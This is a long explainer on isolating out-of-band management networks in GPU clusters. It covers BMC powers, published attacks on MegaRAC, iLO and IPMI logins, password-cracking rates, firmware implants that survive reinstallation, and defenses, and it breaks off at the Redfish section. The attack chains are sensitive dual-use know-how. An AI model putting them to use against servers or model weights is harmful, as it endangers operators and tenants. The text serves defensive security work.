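# Isolating out-of-band management networks for servers, switches and power equipment in GPU clusters

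## What is an out-of-band management network, and what does it connect in a GPU cluster?

An out-of-band management network carries traffic to the management interfaces of servers, switches and power equipment. It is separate from the networks used for jobs, storage and user access. Administrators use it to inspect, restart or reinstall a machine whose operating system has stopped responding. A GPU cluster is a group of servers built around graphics processors and used to train and run large AI models. Its management network connects hundreds or thousands of small controllers, and anyone who controls one can usually control the equipment it manages.

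Suppose a GPU server crashes while the engineer on duty is in another city. Such crashes are routine. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites this figure alongside its own record of 55 days on a 504-GPU cluster. Training software keeps all the servers synchronized, so one failed GPU can stop the whole job.

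The usual repair for a GPU failure is a restart. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures in NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips, describes how operators let the other jobs on the server finish, reboot it, run a health check and put it back to work. The expected time was about 18 minutes per failure, yet GPU downtime still totaled 5,700 server-hours. A running operating system can carry out the reboot command, but if it has hung, the engineer needs a way into the machine that doesn't depend on it.

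### The controller on the server's board

That path leads to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's board that controls power, console, boot media and firmware. Cisco (2026), in its guide to a server with eight GPUs, lists the tools available to an engineer who logs in to the BMC with a web browser. An event log records faults in power, temperature and hardware, and a remote screen and keyboard let the engineer see where start-up stopped. The power menu offers a graceful restart, a forced restart and a full power cycle. If the system disk is damaged, the engineer can attach an installation image over the network and rebuild the server without anyone touching the machine. An intruder who obtains the engineer's login can use all of these tools too.

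The BMC works when the server is off because it runs from a low-power auxiliary circuit, which the server's power supply feeds whenever it has mains power. The main processors stay off until someone switches the server on. The BMC also has its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system and list of accounts. In *Lights Out*, slides from August 2026, the security researcher HD Moore calls it "an always-on server attached to your server". It starts before any of the server's own software and keeps running after the server shuts down, until the mains power is cut.

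A BMC can connect to the network either through its own port, with a separate cable to its own switch port, or through a shared network port, where its traffic goes through the server's ordinary network card. The server's operating system can usually also communicate with the BMC through a host interface, which is any channel between the two inside the server.

Most of the traffic uses one of two standards. IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface) is the older one. It normally runs on UDP port 623, and administrators still use it for tasks such as opening a server's text console remotely. It is being replaced by Redfish, a web interface over HTTPS that programs can call. According to NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries*, Redfish is already the default for switching servers on and off in NVIDIA's cluster software, with IPMI as the alternative. Many manuals still call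 the whole out-of-band network "the IPMI network", whichever protocol runs on it.

### Other equipment with a management port

A switch that has lost its configuration may be unreachable over any network, so most switches also have a serial port, which provides a text connection that works without network settings. A console server makes the serial ports of many switches and other machines accessible over a network. Rack power strips, called power distribution units (PDUs), can also have network interfaces. Networked PDUs can measure power at individual outlets and switch them off and back on, which restarts a device even when its controller has hung.

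GPU servers often contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, operating system and management port. NVIDIA's DPU is called BlueField. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* prescribes a mode for its GB300 racks in which all network traffic to the server first passes through a virtual switch on the DPU. The DPU also has its own baseboard management controller (BMC), with a 1 Gb/s port for the management network. One physical server can therefore have two or three management controllers.

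The head node is a server that installs, boots and controls the other servers in the cluster. It has to reach their BMCs so that it can switch them on to install an operating system.

Operators keep these devices apart from everything else in several ways. A VLAN is a logical network that shares physical switches with other logical networks, and only the switches' configuration separates them. Devices on the same VLAN can normally communicate freely, but a switch setting called port isolation, or a private VLAN, prevents this. An access control list (ACL) is a set of rules on a switch, router or firewall that determines which traffic may pass. A jump host is a hardened machine that administrators must go through to reach a protected network.

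### The four networks of a cluster

A GPU cluster normally has four networks, and a server connects to all of them. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* chapter for the GB200, a rack that holds 72 GPUs, describes each in turn. (It counts a fifth, NVLink, which joins the GPUs inside a single rack.)

The compute fabric carries the data that GPUs in different servers exchange during a job. It is the fastest of the four networks between racks. Each GB200 server has four 400 Gb/s connections to it, which in this design use InfiniBand, a networking technology built for very low delay. The storage network carries training data to the servers and carries away checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Two of the four Ethernet ports on each server's pair of DPUs connect to the storage network.

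The in-band management network connects administrators and cluster software to the servers' operating systems. Head nodes install software over it, and users reach the job scheduler and their home directories through it. It also links the cluster to outside services such as code repositories. Its users include tenants, which are customers or teams that use part of a shared cluster, sometimes with full administrator rights on their servers. Administrators cannot use the in-band network to manage a server whose operating system is down.

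The out-of-band network connects the management ports of servers, switches, storage, head nodes and PDUs. It is comparatively slow, mostly 1 Gb/s over copper cable, but that is ample for console text and power commands. In NVIDIA's design, it is used daily as well as in emergencies, because the software that manages the InfiniBand and NVLink fabrics runs over it. Operators who plan only for emergency use will underestimate how many programs need access to it.

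The names of these networks vary between manuals, which can confuse readers. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* calls the compute fabric "East-West" or "back-end" and the network to the outside "North-South" or "front-end". NVIDIA's guide for cloud providers, *Data Center Architecture*, calls the out-of-band network the Secure Management Network.

### How many interfaces one rack contains

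Each GB200 rack in a DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's reference design for large clusters, holds 18 compute trays (servers with four GPUs each) and nine NVLink switch trays, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. Every tray has a BMC, so each rack has at least 27, and the standard building block of eight racks and 576 GPUs has at least 216.

The full number is much higher. Each compute tray also contains two BlueField DPUs, and NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the rack shows a separate management port for each DPU's BMC. The eight power shelves, which convert alternating current for the whole rack, each have a BMC port as well.

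| Equipment in a GB200 rack | Controllers per rack | In eight racks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 144 |
| DPUs, two per compute tray | 36 | 288 |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 72 |
| Power shelves | 8 | 64 |
| Total | 71 | 568 |

NVIDIA's design extends to 9,216 GPUs, or 128 racks. At 71 per rack that is 9,088 controllers, almost one for every GPU.

A rack has more management ports than controllers because each NVLink switch tray has two further ports for its own operating system, which bring the total to 89. The two 48-port switches that serve the rack provide 96 ports, but few operators will connect all 89. The second operating-system port on each switch tray is only a backup for the first, and NVIDIA's *Manual Rack Import Process* says it is generally left unconnected. The guide also says installers can omit the DPU management ports, which are "not used in production", although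 NVIDIA's architecture documents place those ports on the out-of-band network. Without these two groups, a rack needs 44 management cables.

NVIDIA's other documents give different counts. The guide for cloud providers lists one management link per compute tray, while NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* for the later GB300 rack lists three, or 54 per rack for the compute trays alone. The figure for a given cluster has to come from its own cabling. Recording the controllers with empty ports is also useful, because an unplugged DPU still has a working BMC that a single cable would connect to the network.

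The management network also connects equipment outside the GPU racks. Eight GB200 racks need 56 InfiniBand switches for the compute fabric, each with a management port. For the GB300 design, which uses Ethernet for the compute fabric instead, NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 44 switches for that fabric and 11 for storage and in-band traffic across eight racks. Another 16 switches carry the management network itself and also need managing. Lenovo's *Management options*, which covers the same type of rack, states that every device has a dedicated management interface. The network also connects the storage systems and the servers that run the cluster (12 in the GB300 design), each with a BMC.

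The GB200 rack makes little use of PDUs because it has power shelves instead, but PDUs feed the surrounding racks. Designs built from ordinary servers use more of them. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a rack for a newer system, the DGX Rubin NVL8, with eight GPU servers and three PDUs. Each server has a server BMC and a DPU BMC, so the rack has at least 19 management interfaces.

The address plan in NVIDIA's *BCM Networking Setup* gives one block of 256 addresses to the servers that control the cluster, another to PDUs, power equipment and InfiniBand switches, and a block of 512 to every group of four GPU racks. Four full GB200 racks would need 356 addresses if every port were in use, which is too many for a block of 256. The GB200's successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, is now in full production and has the same 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs per rack, so there is no reason to expect it to need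 fewer addresses.

### Reachable in an emergency, and by almost nobody

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* chapter for the Rubin system sets two requirements for the out-of-band network that are sensible but hard to satisfy together. The network must have its own uplinks, so that administrators have a second way into the cluster for "disaster recovery", and ordinary users must never need direct access to its ports.

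On October 4, 2021, Facebook lost both the backbone network that joins its data centres and its out-of-band network (Facebook, 2021). Its DNS servers, which translate names into network addresses, became unreachable, which broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate. The company had to send engineers to the data centres in person.

An operator who wants to avoid that outcome will remove anything from the emergency path that could fail along with the main network. But much of what could fail is there to keep unauthorized people out. If every BMC login goes through the company's central login service, the operator can revoke a departed employee's access in one place, but can't log in to any BMC when that service goes down. A local password on each BMC still works during such an outage, but the login service can't revoke it if an intruder steals it. Similarly,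 a separate uplink keeps working when the main one fails, but it is another way into the network that the operator has to secure.

The operator also cannot keep the management network off except in emergencies, because the head nodes use it all day. NVIDIA's *Management Servers* connects the two head nodes in the Rubin design to both the out-of-band network and the in-band network, where the users are. For a smaller type of cluster, NVIDIA's *Networking* guide allows the management switches to connect upward to a separate network, but still requires a route between the management addresses and the in-band network so that the head nodes can control the servers. Some machine or route always joins the two networks, so the strength of the isolation depends on how tightly that connection is restricted, as well as on whether the management network has its own switches.

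## What can someone who controls a management controller do to a server?

Anyone who crosses that connection and logs in to a BMC has about as much power over the server as a person standing in front of it. Iooss (2019) makes this comparison for Dell's BMC in *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, but adds that the attacker is inside the server, not next to it. Whether the attacker can then reach model weights or training data depends a good deal on how the operator has set up the server.

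An attacker doesn't always need an administrator's login. IPMI sorts accounts into privilege levels, and Moore extracted the level required for each command from many vendors' firmware. The operator level, one step below administrator, was enough to control power in 24 of 25 product entries and to choose the boot device in 25 of 26. In 19 of 22, a level below that of an ordinary user was enough for the server's text console. These are the levels declared in the firmware, and a particular device may enforce stricter ones.

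### Power, console and boot media

A forced power-off ends whatever the server is running, and a synchronized training job loses all its work since the last checkpoint. *BMC&C*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a worse attack, in which malicious code on the BMC shuts the server down every few seconds and locks administrators out of the controller, which they would normally use to recover the machine.

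An intruder could also slow a server without shutting it down. Moore lists vendor commands for AMD servers that limit processor power and slow memory, and six vendors' firmware lets ordinary user accounts run them. In a synchronized job, one slowed server would hold back all the others, and the operator would see poor performance instead of an outage.

Some BMCs can also reach the regulators that set the processor's voltage. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) used weaknesses in a Supermicro board's BMC to raise the voltage beyond its specified range, which permanently damaged Intel Xeon processors. Eclypsium argues that the flaws it found in another company's BMC firmware would allow the same attack over the network, but the only destroyed processors it cites are Chen and Oswald's, and neither group destroyed a GPU.

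The remote keyboard and screen give an intruder little access to a server that is running normally, because the screen normally shows a login prompt and a BMC password doesn't unlock the operating system. The intruder can wait for an administrator to log in through the console and watch the session, or use one that somebody left open. The console is much more dangerous when the intruder also restarts the server, because the start-up menu often accepts keystrokes before any operating system password applies.

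The intruder can use virtual boot media to bypass the installed operating system. They attach a disk image over the network, restart the server from it, and read or change the local disks. On a GPU server, those disks may hold cached training data, checkpoints, the weights of a model in use, and the credentials the server uses to log in to shared storage. The system booted from the image can also use the server's fast network cards, so it may reach the storage network if the storage systems trust any machine at the server's address.

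A restart ends the running job and clears the weights from GPU memory. It also risks attracting attention, though less than elsewhere in a GPU cluster, where crashes and restarts are routine. An intruder who altered a server during a restart could wait for the scheduler to send it another job, then copy the weights and data as they load. This last step is an inference, because the published tests stop once the researchers control the server.

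### Firmware settings and firmware updates

Most BMCs can change the settings of the server's own firmware (UEFI, or BIOS by its older name), which starts the hardware and chooses what to boot. NSA (2023), announcing guidance written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that attackers could use a BMC to disable Secure Boot, which allows only boot software with a trusted signature to run, and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records which software started.

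How much a BMC can change varies by vendor. Moore compiled 1,498 entries from 19 vendors for IPMI commands that affect the host. Of these, 405 concern firmware configuration and boot control, including BIOS passwords and TPM setup. Another 252 give direct access to processors, memory or firmware chips.

Replacing the firmware gives an intruder more control than changing its settings. UEFI code runs on the main processors before the operating system starts, so it can load a malicious bootloader or disable security software. On a GPU server, it could give the intruder control of the operating system that later decrypts the model weights and passes them to the GPUs. An intruder who only wants to cause damage can install broken firmware that leaves the server unable to start.

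Some servers run code from the BMC by design. Dell's BMC presents small virtual disks to the server at start-up, and the server runs privileged software from them before the operating system loads. Moore points out that anyone who takes over the BMC can also run privileged software on the server this way.

### NVIDIA's study of AMI firmware

NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team has tested the route from a BMC to the server behind it. While analyzing a piece of NVIDIA's own hardware, the team found several remotely exploitable flaws in its MegaRAC firmware, according to *Breaking BMC*, a conference talk by two team members (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2023). American Megatrends (AMI) makes MegaRAC, and many server manufacturers use it in their products. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities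 and wrote working exploits for nine, using a firmware image without the source code.

One attack began with a known flaw in IPMI that gives anyone with a valid username the data needed to guess that account's password offline. The firmware also leaked usernames. It compared the submitted name with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first difference, so the response time revealed how many initial characters were correct. A comparison that always takes the same time would prevent this.

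An attacker could exploit another flaw without a username. The login code copied input into a fixed amount of memory without checking the input's length, which let an attacker run their own code on the BMC before any password check. The team lists five defenses in modern systems that make such mistakes harder to exploit, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses. This firmware had none of them, and the team reports that the exploit was not difficult to write.

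After logging in, the team used other flaws to gain more access. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them, and a programming interface allowed the team to retrieve and decrypt the entire user database. A second interface let a logged-in user read and change the memory of a running management program. The team used it to turn on a hidden file-download feature, which they combined with another flaw to copy the BMC's password file. Both interfaces were on by default.

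The team used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's bootloader settings. This gave them a command line on the server's operating system without a username or password for it. Secure Boot was off in this test, and the disk was unencrypted. The team also recovered the original BMC firmware from old update files on the disk for further study.

Secure Boot would not necessarily have stopped them. NVIDIA notes that an attacker could turn it off through the BMC if no password protects the UEFI settings. The team also disabled Secure Boot on real hardware through a separate interface that let the BMC read and write the flash chip holding the server's firmware and settings. In their talk, Tereshkin and Zabrocki describe a chain of about a dozen bugs that ends with a persistent implant in that chip.

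The study therefore shows that an attacker can take over a server that lacks two common protections, and can remove one of those protections through the BMC. It doesn't include an attack on an encrypted disk. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI so that AMI could fix them, and published its own vulnerability notices so that its customers could act sooner. Patches solve only part of the problem. Opening the remote console and restarting the server are normal functions of the product, so an intruder with a valid administrator password can do both without using any of the 18 flaws.

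### Why reinstalling the operating system doesn't clean the controller

An administrator who suspects an intrusion will often erase the server's disk and reinstall the operating system. Neither this nor replacing the disk affects the BMC, which keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on its own flash chip. An account the intruder added to the BMC will still be there when the server returns to service.

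Updating the BMC's firmware is a better remedy, but the BMC itself installs the update and reports its version, and the intruder may still control it. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* (2018) describes a backdoor that survived firmware updates and kept working while the server was off. The iLOBleed implant, which researchers found on HPE servers in 2021, simulated firmware updates without installing them.

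An intruder may not need to alter the firmware to keep control of a BMC. Moore describes a flaw in which the BMC accepts a configuration backup without checking for a signature. A malicious backup can add a program that runs with full privileges each time the BMC starts, and resetting the controller doesn't remove it. Checking only the firmware image wouldn't reveal this program. Moore's team confirmed the flaw on about four generations of hardware.

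Eclypsium warns that administrators can easily mistake an implant for faulty hardware, and that removing one may require special tools or soldering, depending on the vendor. In a cluster that rents whole servers to one tenant after another, an implant left by one tenant could survive reinstallation and still be there for the next. A published summary of Demirkapi's talk *Metal-as-a-Disservice* at the DEF CON 33 security conference describes BMC takeovers on rented GPU servers, and backdoors in add-in card firmware that survived reinstallation.

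Security software on the server runs on the main processors, so it can't inspect the BMC. It may detect some of the consequences, such as a restart or a new virtual USB drive. But keystrokes from the BMC appear to come from an ordinary USB keyboard, so the software can't distinguish an intruder from an administrator. It also doesn't run when the server starts from other media. The BMC's log may record the login, but an intruder with full control of the BMC could erase the log, which is a reason to send a copy to another machine as events happen.

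### Can the BMC read the server's memory?

If a BMC can read and write main memory directly, an intruder who controls it could steal encryption keys or change a running operating system without restarting the server. In *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues demonstrated this kind of access by installing modified firmware on HPE's iLO 4 controller. Their test server was infected with NotPetya, malware that encrypts disks. They recovered the encryption key from memory in under a third of a second, then changed the malware's code in memory so that it decrypted the disk.

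Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* reports a read speed of about 1 MB/s with the same modified firmware. At that speed, copying a terabyte of memory would take more than 11 days, which rules out stealing very large models this way. Synacktiv says the demonstration's design limited its speed and a better implant would be faster. Synacktiv also placed its own code in a running Linux kernel in 2 minutes and 38 seconds. Code there could read memory at full speed and send the contents out through the server's ordinary network cards.

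The iLO 4 is found in older HPE servers, and the result may not apply to other servers. Iooss looked for a similar path on a Dell server with an iDRAC 8 controller and didn't find one, but hadn't finished studying one component. In the slides for *iDRACKAR*, Iooss calls access through that component probable but doesn't demonstrate it. Moore lists this work in his slides as a case of a BMC reading the server's memory, but Iooss reports the opposite in the article.

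ASPEED chips, which Supermicro and other manufacturers use for their BMCs, are closer to what a GPU cluster is likely to contain. In August 2026, Moore described memory access on these chips as work in progress. The older models can reach only the first 4 GiB of memory, while the AST2600 has a route that allows writing but not reading. None of these experiments read GPU memory. Direct memory access is therefore proven on some controllers and plausible on others, but the threat is serious even without it, because an attacker can already get into the server through the console and boot media.

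### What protections on the server can prevent

Disk encryption would have protected the files in NVIDIA's test from an intruder who started the server from other media. It wouldn't have stopped the intruder from erasing the disk, and it offers little protection once the server is running, because the key is then in memory. Nobody can type a passphrase at hundreds of servers after each restart, so servers in a large cluster have to get their keys automatically, from a TPM or over the network. If a server gets its key without first checking which software has started, an intruder who alters the boot process may get the key too.

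Secure Boot blocks unsigned bootloaders and operating systems, but an intruder can still attach and boot an ordinary Linux rescue disk, because it carries a valid signature. As NVIDIA showed, a BMC may also be able to turn Secure Boot off. If the operator has the TPM release the disk key only while Secure Boot is on and the firmware is unchanged, turning Secure Boot off leaves the disk locked. NSA's *UEFI Defensive Practices Guidance* (2017) recommends using the TPM to check the firmware's integrity and setting administrator and user passwords for UEFI.

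A UEFI password prevents an intruder at the remote console from changing settings through the UEFI menu. It may not help against a BMC that can write to the firmware's flash chip, since writing to the chip bypasses the menu, though NVIDIA doesn't report a test with a password set. Some vendors also provide BMC commands that manage the UEFI password itself.

An IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of memory each device can access, so it can limit a BMC's direct memory access but not its control of power, the console or boot media. Moore found that the IOMMU restricts the ASPEED chips, but that an intruder who can alter the UEFI configuration may be able to start the server with it disabled. Some virtual machine configurations also expose a guest's memory to the BMC even with the IOMMU on.

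GPU confidential computing gives the strongest protection for weights and data during a job, because it is designed to keep them safe even if the server's own operating system is compromised. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, explains that Intel's TDX technology isolates the tenant's virtual machine from the host, while the GPU's confidential mode protects data on the GPU. The tenant can check evidence that both are active before sending any weights. An intruder who reaches the host through its BMC should then be unable to read the weights, even with full administrator rights.

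The intruder can still stop the job, because the host starts the virtual machines, assigns the GPUs and, on NVIDIA's B300 HGX servers, manages the switches that connect the GPUs. Any weights that the tenant stores unencrypted elsewhere also remain exposed. On the earlier Hopper GPUs, the protection slowed work that moves a lot of data between the processor and GPU, though inference that is mostly computation ran at close to normal speed.

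Outsiders can also check the protection only to a limited extent. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They tested whether data stays protected between processor and GPU, a narrower question than what a hostile BMC could do, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Chen and Oswald used voltage changes both to cause faults in a processor and to destroy one. Technologies such as TDX depend on the processor working correctly, but Chen and Oswald's board predates TDX, so it is unclear whether a similar attack would work against it.

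## Why are the controllers' own logins not enough protection?

An intruder must get past the BMC's login before using any of these powers, but strong passwords alone do not secure that login. IPMI gives anyone who begins to log in a way to test guesses at the password, and some BMC software has flaws that let someone in without a password. Operators can remove some of these weaknesses by changing settings and others by installing updates, but the password-guessing weakness is part of the IPMI standard.

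### Who proves what in an IPMI login

In an IPMI 2.0 login, the administrator and the BMC each prove to the other that they have the account's password, without sending it over the network. An impostor posing as the BMC couldn't provide this proof.

The administrator's software starts by naming an account and sending a random number. The BMC replies with its own random number and an HMAC, a kind of checksum calculated with a secret key. Here the key is the account's password, and the checksum covers both random numbers and other details of the session. The administrator's software repeats the calculation with its own copy of the password. If the results match, the BMC is genuine, and the software sends back a second HMAC, which the BMC checks before opening the session.

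The BMC therefore sends its code before the caller has proved that they know the password. A caller who doesn't know it can break off and keep the code. They already have every other input to the calculation, so they can repeat it on their own computer with different passwords until the result matches. A single reply is enough to test any number of guesses, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). This guessing produces no failed logins on the BMC that could trigger an account lockout or an alarm.

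The security researcher Dan Farmer published this weakness, catalogued as CVE-2013-4786, in 2013. The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2013-4786 Detail*, attributes it to the IPMI 2.0 specification, not to any one product. If a vendor's BMCs withheld the code, standard IPMI software could not log in to them. Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs*, which explains Farmer's findings, offers no easy remedy short of moving every BMC to a separate network.

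Making the administrator go first wouldn't solve the problem, because someone impersonating a BMC could then collect the administrators' codes. It is safer to set up an encrypted connection to a verified BMC before either side uses the password, which is roughly what Redfish does.

The caller must name an account, and Moore found that some BMCs refuse to answer for names that don't exist. This offers little protection when the username is predictable. Several years ago, Supermicro began giving each server its own factory password but kept the username ADMIN on all of them. On the AMI firmware that NVIDIA studied, response times revealed which usernames were valid.

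GCVE (2013), a public record of the weakness, includes CISA's October 2026 assessment, which listed no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate it. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, because attackers guess the password on their own machines and a login with the right password looks normal.

### Why the BMC has to keep passwords it can read

Most login systems store only a one-way hash of each password, which they can use to check a password but can't turn back into it. Someone who steals the hashes still has to guess the passwords. A BMC with IPMI accounts has to store every IPMI password in recoverable form, because it needs the actual password as the key for its reply.

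In 2013, Rapid7 found that Supermicro BMCs stored passwords in plain text. Vendors now encrypt them, but the protection depends on where they keep the key. Moore found that Supermicro builds the same key into every unit's firmware, so anyone with the public firmware can decrypt an account database exported from any unit. OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system that many manufacturers adapt, derives the key from a file stored beside the passwords. Lenovo's XCC controller uses a security chip and a different key for each board, which limits the damage to one server.

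An intruder who takes over one BMC may be able to read its passwords in full, however long they are, and then log in to any other controller that accepts the same password.

### Two faults that settings can remove

Farmer's 2013 work also covered two faults that people often discuss together with CVE-2013-4786 but that have simple remedies.

At the start of an IPMI session, the two sides choose a cipher suite, which sets how they check identity and protect traffic. Suite 0, often called cipher zero, does neither. Rapid7 reports that HP, Dell and Supermicro BMCs accepted suite 0 logins with any password, as long as the username was valid. An attacker could then add an administrator account. The operator can prevent this by disabling suite 0.

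The list of suites a BMC advertises is a poor guide to whether it accepts suite 0, so this is worth testing. On companies' internal networks, Moore found 40,205 devices that listed suite 0 but only 1,576 that completed a session with it. An audit based on the list alone would have overstated the number of devices that accept suite 0 by a factor of about 25.

The other fault is that many BMCs once came with an enabled account that had an empty username and often an empty password. The account was awkward to use directly, but Rapid7 showed that it could have enough privilege to reset a named user's password. Operators should disable these accounts, IPMI 1.5 and the option that permits logins without authentication, as Help Net Security also advises.

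Turning off cipher suite 0 and removing empty accounts does not fix CVE-2013-4786. The BMC will still send a password-derived code to a caller who names a valid account.

### How long it takes to guess a password

Supermicro's specification gives its factory password as exactly ten capital letters, which allows 26^10 combinations, or about 141 trillion. Help Net Security reports that the security company Lava estimated a server with eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour, which works out to about 39 billion guesses per second.

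The table applies the same rate to other kinds of password. The last row assumes that each character is chosen at random from the 62 uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits.

| Password | Possible values | Time to try all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Eight digits | 10^8 | 0.003 seconds |
| Eight characters from a set of 34 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 46 seconds |
| Ten capital letters | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1 hour |
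| Twenty random letters and digits | 7 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^17 years |

On average, an attacker finds the password halfway through the search. HPE has used both eight-character formats for factory passwords. Moore examined photographs of eleven HPE labels, and six of the passwords had only digits. His team had searched the full eight-digit range but not all of the larger one. The larger range seems to offer little more protection, since Lava's eight-GPU server needed 32 seconds for each HPE code. That is somewhat faster than the table implies, so the rate of 39 billion is a rough guide.

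Lava also tested the Supermicro format on two controllers at a US company that rents out GPU servers and permits security testing of its internet-facing systems. Both had current Supermicro boards, and Lava recovered a password in the factory format from each. Lava didn't log in with the passwords, but they are almost certainly correct, because a wrong password has almost no chance of producing the same code. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it.

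These passwords were unique to each server. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026) reports that Supermicro replaced its shared default password with unique ones in November 2019. Unique passwords stop an attacker from using one password from a manual on every server, but they don't stop guessing when the passwords are short and their format is public. Supermicro accepted that Lava's scenario was plausible, repeated its advice to change factory passwords during setup, and said it would consider longer passwords or a wider set of characters for future hardware.

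A long random password is impractical to guess even with far more GPUs. An attacker with 8,000 GPUs, a thousand times as many as Lava assumed, could try every ten-letter password in under four seconds, but would still need about 600 trillion years for the 20-character one. IPMI 2.0 allows passwords of at most 20 characters. The password has to be random because an attacker will try common words, names and patterns first.

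Some BMCs can use SHA-256 in the login calculation instead of the older SHA-1 or MD5. Each guess then takes more work, but the BMC still sends the code first. Moore reports that John the Ripper, a public password-testing program, can now run the SHA-256 calculation on GPUs too.

SecurityBrief US reports Lava's view that stronger passwords alone can't fix the problem while IPMI is exposed to the internet. A random 20-character password would defeat guessing, but Lava's conclusion is still right because an attacker sometimes doesn't need the password.

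### Flaws that make the password irrelevant

Eclypsium disclosed one such flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC firmware in March 2025. A specially made web request gets past the login, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*. The firmware relied on information in the request that the sender could forge, so a longer administrator password would not have helped. The flaw has the maximum severity score, 10.0. On June 25, 2025, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers have used, and Moore notes that it was the first BMC flaw on that list.

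A patch exists, but operators usually can't get it from AMI. They have to obtain it from their server's manufacturer, and BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* warns that installing it requires testing and downtime. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* names Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the companies that have used MegaRAC, though not necessarily in every product. (runZero is the company that Moore co-founded.)

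Eclypsium had already reported a login bypass in MegaRAC in July 2023. Its *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes the 2025 research as building on that flaw, which also involved forged information in a web request. An operator who promptly installed the 2023 fix could still have needed another one in 2025.

Other vendors have had similar flaws. CVE-2026-20093, for example, lets attackers bypass the password on Cisco's management controllers. Operators of Cisco servers should compare each model's firmware with the fixed versions in Cisco's advisory.

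An attacker may also be able to take over a session after an administrator has logged in. CERT Coordination Center's *BMC software fails to validate IPMI session* (2024) describes BMCs that used predictable numbers to identify sessions, and others that didn't enforce the protections agreed at login. Someone on the management network could use these faults to send commands, such as to power off or reinstall a server, without knowing the password.

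It can be hard to find out whether a particular server is affected. Of the 29 companies that the center lists, three were affected and five were not. The status of the other 21, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA, was still unknown at the last revision in August 2024. AMI had issued a patch for one of the two flaws and said it couldn't reproduce the other.

Supermicro answered in March 2023 that it was not affected. In 2026, Moore reported predictable session numbers in the ATEN BMC software used on Supermicro's X11 boards. Supermicro's answer may still have been correct, because the attack in the 2024 notice also needed a second predictable number. A vendor's "not affected" may therefore apply only to the exact attack it checked.

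### What runZero reported in August 2026

In August 2026, Moore presented the results of a much wider search. His team used AI models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, then tested promising leads in emulators and on nine physical servers. They confirmed 123 flaws and recorded 396 failed experiments. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but the team also found four ways for someone with no credentials to become an administrator, across three vendors' software.

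Several of the login flaws come from poor record-keeping during the IPMI exchange. The BMC must track which step each caller has reached, which account they named and which methods the two sides agreed on. Some BMCs did not track these details correctly and opened a session for a caller who had never shown that they knew the password. Other software checked the caller's code against a fixed value present in every copy of the firmware instead of using the account's password.

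Another group of flaws affects sessions that are already open. The sender of each IPMI message marks whether the message is encrypted and whether it includes a code for detecting tampering. Three vendors' software relied on those marks and ignored what the two sides had agreed at login. An outsider could therefore insert an unprotected command into an administrator's session, and the BMC would run it with the administrator's privileges. With one vendor's software, the attacker could do this without seeing the administrator's traffic.

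Services other than IPMI also had memory-handling errors that could be triggered before login. On HPE's iLO 4, an error in the SSH service, which provides a remote command line, let the team run code and read the factory password from the controller's storage. They then used that password to log in as an administrator. Changing the factory password would have prevented that login, but it wouldn't have fixed the flaw that let them run code.

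Moore also measured the effect of the new flaws in a sample of 130,448 devices on internal networks. Including these flaws raised the share of devices that an attacker could easily take over without credentials from 8.3% to 29.2%. These figures don't count password guessing.

runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families: OpenBMC, Supermicro IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, H3C HDM, and products from Fujitsu and Raritan. The Raritan products are power equipment, so the findings aren't limited to servers. OpenBMC is especially relevant to GPU clusters because, according to Moore, NVIDIA, Supermicro, Dell and the largest cloud companies all use it. Google researchers had found a login bypass in its IPMI software in 2021, which the project fixed.

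Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, described the new flaws as "largely unpatched" on August 10. runZero held back technical details while vendors worked on fixes, and told operators to follow each vendor's notices. On September 15, runZero published critical login-bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software. A fix in OpenBMC doesn't reach a server until the manufacturer includes it in a firmware release and the operator installs that release, so operators need to check each model separately.

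### Does switching to Redfish solve the problem?

Redfish avoids the weakness in the IPMI login. The administrator's software opens an encrypted HTTPS connection, in which the BMC identifies itself with a certificate, and then sends the password through it. The BMC doesn't give the caller a code for testing password guesses, and Redfish doesn't require the BMC to store the password in recoverable form.

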